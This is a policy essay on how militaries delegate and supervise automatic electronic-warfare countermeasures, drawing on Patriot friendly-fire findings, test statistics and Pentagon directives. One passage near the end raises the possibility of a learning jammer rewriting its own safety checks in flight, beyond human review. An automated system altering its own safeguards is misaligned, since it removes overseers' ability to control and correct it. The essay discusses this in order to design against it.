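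Reusing safety approvals poses a particular risk with systems that learn. The memorandum bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A retrained jammer may behave differently even if it looks the same from outside, so reviewers should treat retraining as a material change until a test shows otherwise. Approval for use on a desert range is also little evidence that a system is safe to use at a base beside an airport.

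Brief self-protection by a fixed program probably deserves its exemption, because review by senior officials would add delay and little knowledge. The case for exempting a jammer is much weaker if it reaches civil receivers over a wide area, composes its own signals or passes targets to a weapon. A military service could require a fuller review of these three kinds of jammer without waiting for a new directive.

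## Deciding what the machine may start and what an operator must approve

American policy allows most automatic countermeasures to enter service without senior review, so commanders largely decide when to use them. Armed forces already control jamming through a chain of permissions. This rests on the assumption that a person decides to transmit, but an automatic response can start before anyone in the chain knows about it.

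### Who may order jamming, and who may stop it

American doctrine gives commanders "electromagnetic attack control authority", the power to order forces to transmit or to stop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) tells the commander of a joint force to pass this authority down to the lowest level where people know what else is using the spectrum, have positive control of the jammer, and can monitor and correct its transmissions. A spectrum staff collects transmission requests from every part of the force, looks for conflicts and issues a single plan. Crews who jam must follow the control authority's procedures and the rules of engagement.

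The staff also keeps a joint restricted frequency list of what crews must not jam. It should include distress frequencies and those used by the force's own radios and radars. The list can even protect an enemy radio link, because intelligence staff may learn more from listening to it than the force would gain by jamming it. A machine cannot detect that intelligence value from the signal alone.

In NATO and other multinational operations, a combined electromagnetic warfare coordination cell does this work, and American commanders follow the multinational procedures that the United States has ratified. A jammer that moves from national to NATO command may therefore need a new list and new permissions before it flies.

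Approval takes much longer for training at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* (2011), which a later edition may have replaced, requires units to request clearance for nationally controlled frequencies 60 days ahead. Aircrews must then notify controllers at least 10 minutes before they start. Even with clearance to drop a burst of chaff, a crew needs final approval from a controller immediately before the drop.

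The manual also sets out how to stop jamming. The order is "cease buzzer" ("buzzer" is radio shorthand for jamming). Anyone entitled to use the frequency can request this for flight safety, by calling the jamming aircraft directly or through a controller. The crew must stop at once, confirm it and log the request. The command centre that watches for attacks on North America can also end any jamming that interferes with its surveillance, which helps safeguard radars that warn of nuclear attack.

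### Where an automatic response bypasses the chain

An automatic jammer transmits before anyone can ask for permission. In effect, the commander gave the order hours earlier by allowing automatic mode, without knowing which radar the jammer would encounter or who would be nearby. That may be a sound decision, but the commander should make it deliberately and record it, because switching on automatic mode in the cockpit now amounts to an order to transmit.

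The restricted list works only if the jammer's software contains it. Staff update the list during operations, but an aircraft that took off at six may still be carrying the five o'clock version at nine. If a friendly unit moves to a new frequency at seven, the jammer may treat that frequency as a permitted target for two hours.

The order to stop can also arrive too late or not at all, because it travels by voice to a person. Suppose an airliner's crew take 20 seconds to notice and report interference, a controller takes 20 more to find the source and call the jamming aircraft, and the pilot switches off the jammer 5 seconds later. A 10-second automatic response would have ended 35 seconds earlier. The order would help against a jammer that had been transmitting for an hour, but only if it reached the jamming aircraft's crew, whose radio the jammer might be blocking. If the pilot stops the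 transmission but leaves the jammer in automatic mode, the next alarm will start it again. A stop command should therefore switch off the transmitter and cancel the automatic mode, which should return only when a person decides to restore it.

### Five controls and how they fail

Commanders can combine several controls. The table also shows what happens when an uncrewed aircraft loses its radio link to the operator, because an opponent may cut that link on purpose.

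| Control | What it guards against | How it fails | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent mode | False alarms that the operator can recognise | Approval comes too late, or the operator approves everything | No response can start |
| Automatic mode with a veto | Mistakes that the operator notices in time | The machine acts before the operator can object | The machine acts as if nobody objected |
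| Standing limits | Responses in the wrong place, at the wrong time or on the wrong frequency | The limits go out of date, or the aircraft has the wrong position | They still work, but nobody can update them |
| Cap on repeated responses | Empty dispensers, and exchanges that build up | A real attack outlasts the cap | It still works, but nobody can raise it |
| Stop command | Long or repeated transmissions | It comes late or leaves automatic mode on | It does not arrive |

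Standing limits and caps are the only controls here that still work when the link is lost, because they are already on board. Limits tied to place usually rely on satellite navigation. If a false navigation signal makes an aircraft's computer place it over the sea when it is over a town, it might release flares there. The software should therefore apply the strictest limits set for any part of the route whenever the aircraft's position is in doubt.

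In the invented exchange between the patrol aircraft and the missile battery, a cap of one response a minute would have let the aircraft jam the radar at 1 second but not jam harder and release chaff at 3.5 seconds. The battery's crew would have had one disturbance to explain instead of what looked like the start of an attack. In wartime, the same cap could leave the aircraft defenceless against a second missile 10 seconds after the first, so commanders should set the cap for the situation rather than have it built in permanently.

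### A two-second veto

On an undated page about autonomous electronic warfare, BAE Systems denies that its products are autonomous weapons because they keep a human "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises the machine and can intervene. The same page describes systems that sense, decide and act "without hands-on input from human operators" and respond faster than any human could. Both claims can be true of a jammer that runs for an hour, but they are hard to reconcile for a flare, because nobody can supervise the individual release if the machine is faster than any person. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon can also count as autonomous even when a person supervises it.

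Suppose a dispenser displays a message that it will release flares, then waits two seconds for an operator to veto the release. The operator has to notice the message, judge the warning and press a switch. If one operator in six can do this in time, and operators recognise half of all false alarms, the veto stops about one wrong release in 12, and the log will list the other 11 as supervised by an operator.

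The wait also delays every correct release. With the missile from the earlier example, a machine that reacts in a tenth of a second can respond in time to a launch from as close as about 1.6 km. Adding a two-second wait raises that minimum to nearly 2.8 km, slightly worse than for a crew who react in two seconds by themselves. The veto therefore removes the speed advantage that justified automatic release, while preventing few mistakes.

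A veto is more useful when the response lasts long enough for an operator to interrupt it. An operator who needs 6 seconds to recognise a mistake can still cut a five-minute transmission to 6 seconds. An operator cannot recall flares and can only change the mode before the next release.

### When asking for consent is the danger

Each request for consent takes time and attention, so consent mode may be less safe than it seems. If four radars threaten an aircraft at once and the crew need 3 seconds to approve each response, the fourth response starts after 12 seconds. If the crew have only 10 seconds, the missile from the fourth battery arrives before they have approved the response to it. Grouping the requests into one would solve this, but the crew could no longer judge each radar separately.

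Frequent requests also change how operators respond to them. Some stop heeding alarms, as happened on USS Stark, and others may approve every request to get back to flying. Approving everything has the same effect as automatic mode, with a delay, and is worse than openly using automatic mode because every release will be falsely recorded as a person's judgment.

Designers can reduce the number of approval requests by having the machine send one only when the operator is likely to have information it lacks. In clear weather, for example, the pilot might see an airliner out of the window.

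### The Patriot shootdowns

The best public evidence on supervising a fast machine comes from Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Nothing suggests that the software was learning, so a fixed program made both identifications. The crew apparently ordered the shot at the Tornado, but the battery that hit the F/A-18 was reportedly set to fire by itself once its crew had readied the launchers.

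The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board described as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two fatal errors would mean an error rate of one in a million, so a system that looks almost perfect in trials can still kill people on its own side.

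Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, studied how the crews had come to trust the system so much, after the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre noticed what he called "absolute trust in automation" and asked for help. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army and its suppliers had neither fully fixed the fault nor covered it in training. Crews practised fixed drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. By 2003 the operators were supervising a largely automatic system, but the Army still trained and staffed its crews much as before.

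These findings don't prove that overtrust caused the deaths. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It also blamed the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, which "performed very poorly", and weak links between air defence systems. A sceptical operator would have had the same unreliable identification and might still have fired. Hawley's study also covers just two incidents, and was made by people who knew how they ended. Two of 11 American engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent.

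Crews also had reasons to leave the system in automatic mode. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare the thousands of people who might die if a crew let a missile through with the fewer than ten who would die if the crew shot down a friendly aircraft. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing makes sense whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1 per cent. But at 4,000 friendly flights per missile, the chance before looking at the radar is only 0.025 per cent. Firing would be justified only if the software's classification made a missile about 40 times as likely, and crews could not judge whether it did without knowing how often the software was wrong.

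*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing after the friendly-fire shootdowns recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units". The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and expected future wars to be harder on the crews. But all nine of Patriot's engagements against missiles succeeded or probably did, and a manual system might have done worse against 20 missiles at once. The evidence better supports switching between manual and automatic modes to suit the situation than always using one of them.

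In a third incident, an American fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot battery that had mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. An automatic jammer on the fighter would probably also have mistaken the radar for a hostile one, but it would have blinded the battery for a few seconds instead of destroying its equipment. That favours non-lethal responses, though a few seconds of blindness would matter a great deal if a ballistic missile were on its way.

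Patriot fires missiles, so its errors can do far more harm than a wasted flare, but the operators' position is similar. They see a conclusion on a screen, have little independent information and are under pressure to act. Hawley counts supervision as effective only if soldiers make the final decision to fire and do not uncritically accept the machine's advice. By that standard, nobody effectively supervises the individual release of an automatic flare. People control releases by setting limits beforehand and watching for patterns, such as a third release in ten minutes over a quiet coast.

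This kind of supervision takes more skill than pressing a button. IEEE AESS's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare (EW) as a Training Aid*, a lecture abstract, argues that learning systems will probably move people to higher-level work instead of replacing them, which may increase the need for experts. An air force that buys automatic jammers to save on trained specialists may therefore repeat the Army's mistake with Patriot.

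### A delegation table

The table below scores six responses from 1 to 3. A higher score strengthens the case for letting the machine start the response.

- **Time:** 3 means that people often cannot decide fast enough, and 1 means that they can usually decide before the mission.
- **Reach:** 3 means that the effects stay close to the aircraft or ship, and 1 means that they can extend for hundreds of kilometres.
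- **Reversibility:** 3 means that the effect ends when the crew switch the equipment off, and 1 means that they cannot undo it.
- **Reading:** 3 means that an adversary would probably see self-defence, and 1 means that it would probably see an attack.

| Response | Time | Reach | Reversibility | Reading | Peacetime patrol | Crisis | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flares | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Consent | Automatic, within strict limits | Automatic |
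| Chaff | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Consent | Consent | Automatic, away from unprotected ships |
| Towed decoys | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Consent | Consent | Automatic |
| Self-protection jamming | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Consent | Consent | Automatic, with a cap |
| Jamming in support of others | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Manual, for cleared training only | Manual, on a senior commander's order | Consent to start, then automatic changes within the approved plan |
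| False navigation signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Forbidden | Manual, on a senior commander's order | Manual, on a senior commander's order |

The scores are judgements, and a planner with better information should change them. They should not be added together, because urgency does not reduce the danger a jammer poses to an airliner. The time score determines whether the machine may start a response. In peacetime, people start every response. In a crisis, the machine may start only responses that score 3 for time, and in war it may start those that score at least 2. The other columns determine how strict the conditions are.

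None of the responses scores 3 for reading. Flares might once have scored 3, but Chinese fighters have released them near foreign aircraft so often that crews may now see them as a threat. Chaff scores 1 for reversibility because it can drift for hours. A false navigation signal can leave faults in a receiver after the aircraft has flown out of range, and opponents in different places may each interpret the signal differently. There is almost never a reason to start sending a false navigation signal within seconds.

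Deploying a towed decoy and transmitting from it are separate decisions. The crew can put the decoy out on its cable before entering a dangerous area, which disturbs nobody, and let the machine decide only when to transmit. The table entry covers transmission. Over populated ground, the crew should decide whether to cut the cable, because the decoy will land on whatever is below.

The columns describe how dangerous the area is, not whether a state of war legally exists. A transport helicopter landing where insurgents have heat-seeking missiles should use the wartime entry for flares even if its government is not at war. The entries assume that the system runs a fixed program. A learning system that can invent responses should use its crisis settings in war and its peacetime settings in a crisis.

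#### Flares in a crisis

Supporters of automatic release can point out that in a crisis, a surprise missile becomes likely and losing a crew could push a government into war. Flares affect only the immediate area. If 1 per cent of alarms are real, losing an aircraft costs $50 million, and flares halve the chance of loss, then automatic release pays as long as a wrong release costs less than about $250,000 on average.

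Opponents can use the same numbers. The average cost of a wrong release reaches $250,000 if one in 2,000 starts an exchange of fire that costs $500 million. Nobody has measured that chance, and it is surely higher when a frightened pilot is 100 metres away. Opponents would also say that a crisis is the worst time for governments to have to explain software errors to each other.

The table supports automatic release, but the strict limits should include a switch to consent mode while a foreign aircraft is flying close alongside. Missiles have a minimum range, so a fighter in that position normally has to drop back before it can fire one. A crew watching the fighter can restore automatic mode when it drops back. If nobody on board can watch it, the case for consent mode is much weaker.

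#### Support jamming in open war

Supporters of fully automatic jammers argue that radars now change frequency too quickly for a person to follow, and that a gap of a few seconds in jamming can expose a whole strike force. One pilot may also have to supervise several uncrewed jammers. If four jammers each propose a change every 30 seconds and the pilot takes 4 seconds to review each proposal, the reviews take up 32 seconds of every minute, a workload few pilots could handle over enemy territory while still flying well.

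The case for keeping a person in charge is that staff have hours to check the jamming plan against the restricted list, and a mistake can affect friendly missile defences as well as the target. Somebody at headquarters may also know that a rescue helicopter has just started using a nearby frequency, information the machine does not have.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. People have time to decide whether to jam, where, in which bands and until when, but they may not have time to decide how to follow a radar that has just changed frequency. The table therefore requires an operator's consent to start jamming and lets the machine make adjustments within the approved bands and area. If the radar moves to a frequency outside those bands, the machine must get an operator's approval to follow it, even though the strike force may be exposed during the wait.

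### Crewed jammers and uncrewed escorts

Crewed jamming aircraft still come closest to the three conditions in American doctrine. The US Navy's EA-18G Growler carries a second crew member to run its electronic warfare equipment. The Air Force's EA-37B, a converted business jet whose unit began training flights in 2025, has a larger mission crew in the cabin. The crews can compare the jammer's display with radio reports, and they can switch the jammer off even if every outside link fails. They may still know little about civil receivers beyond their sensors' horizon.

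Uncrewed escorts are starting to take over the most dangerous part of this work, flying close to the radar. In May 2025 Britain announced StormShroud, a small drone with a jammer meant to blind enemy radars ahead of the Royal Air Force's fighters. Two prototypes of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones designed to fly with crewed fighters, made their first flights in August and October 2025. The service has named electronic warfare as one of their possible roles. Public descriptions do not establish how much any of these aircraft may start without an operator.

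The United States is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes under one headquarters. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The reported deadlines cover matters such as choosing a commander, robotics careers and purchasing powers. Someone will also have to decide who controls jamming when one command's drone flies in an area where another commander has the authority to order transmissions.

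Self-protection is worth less on an uncrewed escort. If losing the escort costs $5 million instead of $50 million and a crew, the harm from a wrong release must be ten times smaller to justify automatic flares. Commanders can therefore accept more escort losses to avoid an incident, so a strict peacetime setting is easier to defend for uncrewed escorts than for a helicopter full of soldiers.

Losing the link is harder to plan for. If the escort stops jamming when the link drops, an opponent can silence it by jamming the link, and the strike force loses its cover. If it keeps jamming, no operator can stop it, even if it is blocking a friendly radar. The escort's own transmissions may also cut the link, in which case the operator would lose control whenever it jammed.

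One compromise is a permission that expires. Suppose the operator's equipment renews the escort's permission every 30 seconds, and each renewal lasts 3 minutes. If the escort loses the link, it can keep jamming for another 2.5 to 3 minutes. That may be too long in a crisis, when the permission could last 40 seconds instead. In war, if the strike force needs 8 minutes to cross the defended area, a 3-minute permission could run out while the force is still inside, so 10 minutes would be more sensible. The renewal should come from a person who is attending to the escort, because one sent automatically by a computer shows only that the radio works.

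An expiring permission also fits the doctrine. Once the link fails, nobody nearby has positive control of the jammer, so the authority to transmit can come only from what a commander approved earlier. The expiry time sets how long that approval remains valid.

### Who answers for a wrong release

Hawley cautions against laying too much blame on the Patriot operators, who had largely done what the Army trained them to do. He traces the failure to choices that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before. When a countermeasure is wrongly released, investigators naturally start with whoever was operating the system. Hawley's approach works here too, provided that each person is judged on their own decision and what they knew at the time.

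The commander who allowed automatic mode is responsible for allowing it at that place and time, and for the limits set on it. Being asleep at the moment of release is no defence, because the commander had already made the relevant decision. A pilot is responsible for changing the mode without permission, ignoring a limit or disobeying an order to stop. It would be unfair to blame a pilot for not using a veto available for only two seconds, or for trusting a switch marked SEMI that released flares by itself.

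The specialists who wrote the threat library are responsible for entries they should have known were wrong. Officials who approved the system are responsible for the uses they approved and for passing on its known faults. In the Patriot case, tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but the warnings never properly reached the crews. An official who withholds a known fault takes on some of the commander's responsibility, because the commander cannot weigh a risk that nobody has disclosed.

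Suppliers are often harder to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design faults under three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. A fixed program can meet these conditions fairly easily. It is less clear what counts as a precise specification for a system that composes its own responses, so the buyer should list in the contract the responses the system must never produce.

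Some critics argue that learning systems leave a gap in accountability, because nobody intended or foresaw the particular response. Perhaps nobody is liable under criminal law, since serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness. But a commander who lets an unpredictable machine transmit near an air route has made a foreseeable kind of mistake, even if nobody could have predicted the signal. Disciplinary rules can cover that decision, but applying them is fair only if the commander had a realistic alternative and knew how much the machine's behaviour could vary.

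The state remains responsible to other countries for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine started the response. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down. Such a payment helps the families, but a government can make it without identifying who was at fault, and the faulty setting may remain in place. An internal inquiry therefore still needs to establish the mode, the limits and the software version in use, and who approved each.

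## Testing the system and withdrawing its authority when it errs

Blaming a commander for allowing automatic mode is fair only if tests had shown how often the system errs and in what conditions. Testers usually begin with recorded signals, then connect the real equipment to a laboratory simulator, then fly it on an open-air range. Finally, they let the system recommend responses on ordinary flights while the crew make the decisions. The later steps are more realistic but produce far fewer trials.

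### From recordings to supervised flights

Playing recorded signals into the system shows whether it identifies each radar correctly and which response it selects. Recordings are also the cheapest way to test the system on radars it should leave alone, such as airliners' weather radars. One test bench can play 30,000 ten-second recordings in three and a half days. But a recording stays the same whatever the jammer does, so it cannot show whether the response would work. Testers also have only the signals that somebody has intercepted, most of which are probably already in the threat library.

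A closed-loop laboratory simulator reacts to jamming much as a real radar would, so testers can see whether the jamming breaks the radar's track. They can also connect two automatic systems and check whether their reactions to each other escalate, as in the invented exchange with the missile battery. The simulator is only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it. If analysts misjudge a foreign radar and engineers use that estimate for both the simulator and the threat library, the system will pass the test but fail against the real radar.

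An open-air range adds real flight, terrain and weather, as well as interference between the aircraft's own antennas. But armed forces put ranges in remote places and clear the frequencies beforehand to avoid disturbing civil users, so the spectrum there is much quieter than around a port or a large airport. Testers cannot safely switch on a jammer among a hundred airliners to see how it responds to them. They also cannot reproduce signals that an opponent holds back until a war.

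The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, calls for more radars and jammers, and more types of them, to represent a modern threat at a realistic density. It also calls for mobile receivers to record what each radar or jammer transmits. Without that record, analysts may be unable to tell whether the aircraft misidentified a signal or the test range transmitted the wrong one. The Air Force has also limited some tests and exercises to simulators because adversaries could observe them in the open air, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat*.

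Supervised flights are probably the best way to measure false alarms, because they expose the machine to real civil signals in the region where it will operate, and a wrong recommendation does no harm if the crew reject it. Such flights might have revealed the problem with the Army's missile warning system before the Army relied on it in the Middle East.

These flights provide very little evidence about real missiles, because opponents rarely fire any. If the crew did not use a response, the flight cannot show whether it would have worked, and a learning system learns nothing from it. Somebody must decide afterwards which recommendations were wrong. The crew's agreement with a recommendation is weak evidence that it was right, because they may have had no information except the machine's own display.

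### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes no wrong release in *n* independent trials. If the true chance of a wrong release in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is given by:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

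Three hundred trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials. Showing that it is below one in a million, like the rough figure for Patriot, would take about 3 million.

If an aircraft's receivers pick up 50 harmless radars an hour, a system with an error rate of 1 per cent would respond wrongly once every two hours, and one with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so once every 200 hours. If each trial on a range takes 10 minutes, 300 trials take 50 flying hours and 30,000 take 5,000 hours. Claims of very low error rates therefore rest mostly on recordings and simulators, and a buyer should ask how many trials took place in flight.

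One wrong release in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers fix the fault and start counting again, they can make a poor system look good. A system with a true rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a wrong release. With five attempts, and fixes that change nothing, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 22 per cent. The test report should therefore list every run, including those before each fix.

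The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 radars, each recorded once and played 10 times. A fixed program gives the same response to the same recording, so the repeats add nothing and there are really only 30 trials. The upper limit is then about 9.5 per cent. If testers vary the distance, direction and background each time, the repeats add some information. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by

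1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of trials per radar and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper limit is about 5.3 per cent. Adding a new radar usually teaches testers more than playing a familiar one again.

Independent trials, however many, cover only the kinds of signal that testers included. Suppose 1 per cent of the signals on a mission are of a kind nobody tested, and half of those cause a wrong release. The system will then make a wrong release for one signal in 200, even if it passed 30,000 trials on other kinds.

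Testers have to report missed threats alongside wrong releases, because a system that never released anything would make no wrong releases. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging. If a system responds correctly to 285 of 300 simulated attacks, its true success rate probably lies between about 92 and 97 per cent.

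### What the Pentagon's testers have found

EPAWSS has the fullest recent public account of any self-protection system. It warns F-15 crews about radars and can respond with jamming or expendable countermeasures. Specialists load its threat data from a file before flight, which is consistent with a fixed program. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* describes the operational tests, which the Air Force completed in January 2024.

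Testers tried the jamming against two closed-loop simulators in California and tested the radar warning in an Ohio laboratory with realistic background signals. Between August 2023 and January 2024, they flew F-15s over ranges in Florida and Nevada, where other American aircraft played the enemy. DOT&E judged EPAWSS effective in the conditions those ranges could produce, but called its performance "unknown in modern combat environments".

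DOT&E called the jamming "potentially effective", but the flights did not provide enough data to judge it. The simulated threats were not realistic enough, and the Air Force had not collected comparison data without EPAWSS. Suppose 4 of 20 simulated missiles hit a protected F-15. If 16 would have hit an unprotected aircraft, the jammer prevented 12 hits, but if only 4 would have hit, it prevented none. The limited results also differed between ground and flight tests, so good laboratory results for this jammer are weak evidence of how it performs in the air.

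In the tests, EPAWSS's built-in test system also reported equipment faults that did not exist. The public account gives no rate of wrong releases.

In early 2025 the Air Force cleared EPAWSS for full-rate production and gave Boeing a $615.8 million contract to install it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Later tests were supposed to fill the gaps left by earlier ones. DOT&E's *F-15EX Eagle II* reports that testers observed a large exercise in fiscal year 2025 but could not use the data, because the exercise did not represent real operations. The published results are not enough to justify letting EPAWSS start jamming by itself near civil traffic. Buying it may still have been sensible, since it replaces older equipment and the same range limits affect tests of any jammer.

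DOT&E compared the Navy's Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, which supports other aircraft from a distance, with the older jammer. It performed as well against the threats on the test ranges, and sometimes better, according to FlightGlobal. But DOT&E considered it unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable.

DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems across all types of equipment in fiscal year 2025. It judged the testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, a split similar to that of the previous nine years. The office could assess the effectiveness of only 11 systems, and found 4 of them effective (36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years). With so few systems, the drop could easily be chance.

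In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its government staff to 46, about half its previous number. At the end of September, the office had 173 systems under oversight, nearly four for each of those posts. It still published 43 reports that fiscal year, but that does not show the cuts were harmless. They came late in the year, and much of the testing would have been planned before them. The adequacy figures are also the office's own judgements, and an understaffed office might overlook a weakness and call a test adequate. Comparing its later judgements with how the same equipment performs in service would be a better check.

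### When the system changes after approval

A test result applies only to the version of a system that was tested. After the test, specialists update the threat library and engineers retrain the model, and a system that learns may change during flight.

Even a small library update can unintentionally change how the system responds to other radars. If specialists widen the stored frequency range for a missile radar to include a new setting, the range may also take in a harbour radar. After each update, testers should replay all the old recordings and look for changed responses. With a fixed program this is quick, and a person can examine every difference.

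The tools for writing the updates also need testing. Air Force specialists reported 20 deficiencies in the software that assembles EPAWSS's threat files, and DOT&E found the software hard to use and too slow for the service's latest requirements. A tired specialist using it to meet a deadline could easily enter a wrong value, which the aircraft would then use as entered.

Retraining a model can change its response to any signal, including ones it handled well before. Lockheed Martin's engineers retrained their identification model within minutes, but testing it on 30,000 recordings would take one test bench about 83 hours. A hundred benches together could finish in 50 minutes. An air force that wants to update models between flights should therefore buy enough test equipment to test each new model properly before it flies. New software can also arrive faster than it can be flight-tested.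 DOT&E had too little data to judge the latest software for the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter and its EA-18G jamming aircraft, and asked the Navy to finish dedicated tests before fielding later versions.

#### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires new checks when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. The checks must confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states and test each one as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. For AI systems, the directive requires tests of whether people can quickly reprogram the system with new data. Quick reprogramming lets engineers fix dangerous faults sooner, but also introduce them sooner.

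The directive sets no separate rule for learning during a mission. It defines an operating state as a variable or set of variables "reflecting the status of the system". Read literally, this definition could include a learning jammer's scores, so every change in a score would create a new state, and testing each one in flight would be impossible. A more workable reading is that a new state begins when the system can do something it could not do before, such as use a new type of jamming.

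*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". It also requires a record of the models, versions and main datasets used to generate or test software, and performance benchmarks that officials verify before deployment and monitor during operation. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that personnel could be held accountable if AI-generated code causes harm.

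The review rule appears in a section about using AI to develop software, so it is probably meant more for coding assistants than for jammers that adjust themselves. But a jammer that rewrote its own safety checks in flight would create the danger the rule addresses, and nobody could review the change in time. The safest design prevents the learning system from changing those checks, which include the list of forbidden frequencies, the check for protected signals, the cap on repeated responses and the stop command.

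#### Freezing, bounding or approving again

The simplest policy is to freeze the model before take-off. The aircraft then flies with the version that was tested, and investigators can reproduce its decisions. However, an opponent can change a radar during the mission, and the aircraft may not survive to return with a recording of the new signal. A frozen system is also no longer fully cognitive by Haigh's definition.

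Haigh's alternative is to test the learning process rather than a single finished model. Testers could put the same starting model through 300 simulated missions, with the threats in a different order each time and some opponents giving misleading feedback, and check the resulting model after each one. Her measures include how much data the system needs, how fast it learns, how it copes with surprises and whether it can judge its own confidence. The approach is sensible, but each whole mission counts as only one trial. If the model ends all 300 in an acceptable state, testers can claim only that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar missions would leave it in an unacceptable state.

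Limiting learning to tested bounds makes the problem smaller. The system may change which approved response it selects, but it may not add a response or relax a limit. If testers have shown that each approved response causes acceptable harm in every situation where the system may use it, a poor selection may waste the response but should not make it more dangerous to bystanders. A jammer with seven responses and four radar states, like the one Zhang and colleagues simulated, has 28 combinations, so testing each 300 times would take 8,400 trials.

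Sequences of responses are harder to test fully than single responses. Seven responses allow 16,807 different sequences of five, and some sequences may look like an attack even if each response does not. Capping repeated responses reduces the number of sequences. A system that composes its own signals is even harder to test, because a single transceiver can have more than 1,000 controllable settings, by Haigh's count. Testers cannot try all the combinations, so the bounds have to exclude dangerous signals directly.

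The third policy lets the system propose changes based on what it has learned, but people must test and approve each change before it takes effect. This is slow, but it suits changes that add a response, expand the area of use or affect distant receivers. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when a previously reviewed weapon's algorithms or intended use change so much that they fall outside the original approval. Most jammers would never have had the original review, so the service needs to write its own definition of a substantial change.

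A frozen model is the best choice for flares and for peacetime patrols, where a few extra successes would rarely be worth unpredictable behaviour. Bounded learning is easier to justify for self-protection jamming in open war, if the system can return to the frozen version. In every case, the system should use new responses only after renewed approval.

### What to record

Investigators can reconstruct a release only from what the aircraft recorded at the time. The record should include:

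- The received signals, from several seconds before the alarm until the response ends. Nobody can store a petabyte a minute, so the recorder should keep overwriting old data until an alarm makes it save the latest.
- The identification, the closest alternatives and the software's confidence in each.
- The response, whether the system chose it at random, and the reward it recorded afterwards.
- The versions of the software, threat library, model and standing limits. For a learning system, add a copy of its scores just before the release.
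- The mode, the position of every switch that affects release, and who last changed each one.
- The aircraft's position and which sensors supplied it.
- The times of the alarm, any approval or veto, the release and any order to stop.
- The crew's own account, which investigators should take before showing them the recording.

### When to return the system to consent mode

Some errors are serious enough to justify withdrawing automatic authority after one occurrence, while others are cause for suspicion only when they repeat. Commanders should set the triggers for withdrawal before the mission, because a crew under pressure may ignore a fault or switch off a system that is working.

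| Sign of error | What to withdraw |
|---|---|
| The system transmits on a forbidden frequency or releases outside a limit | All automatic responses, on every aircraft with the same software |
| It restarts after an order to stop | All automatic responses, on every aircraft with the same software |
| It makes an implausible identification, such as a missile battery moving at an airliner's speed | Automatic responses to that library entry |
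| It makes two wrong releases in one flight | That type of response on that aircraft |
| Several aircraft make the same wrong release | That type of response across the fleet |
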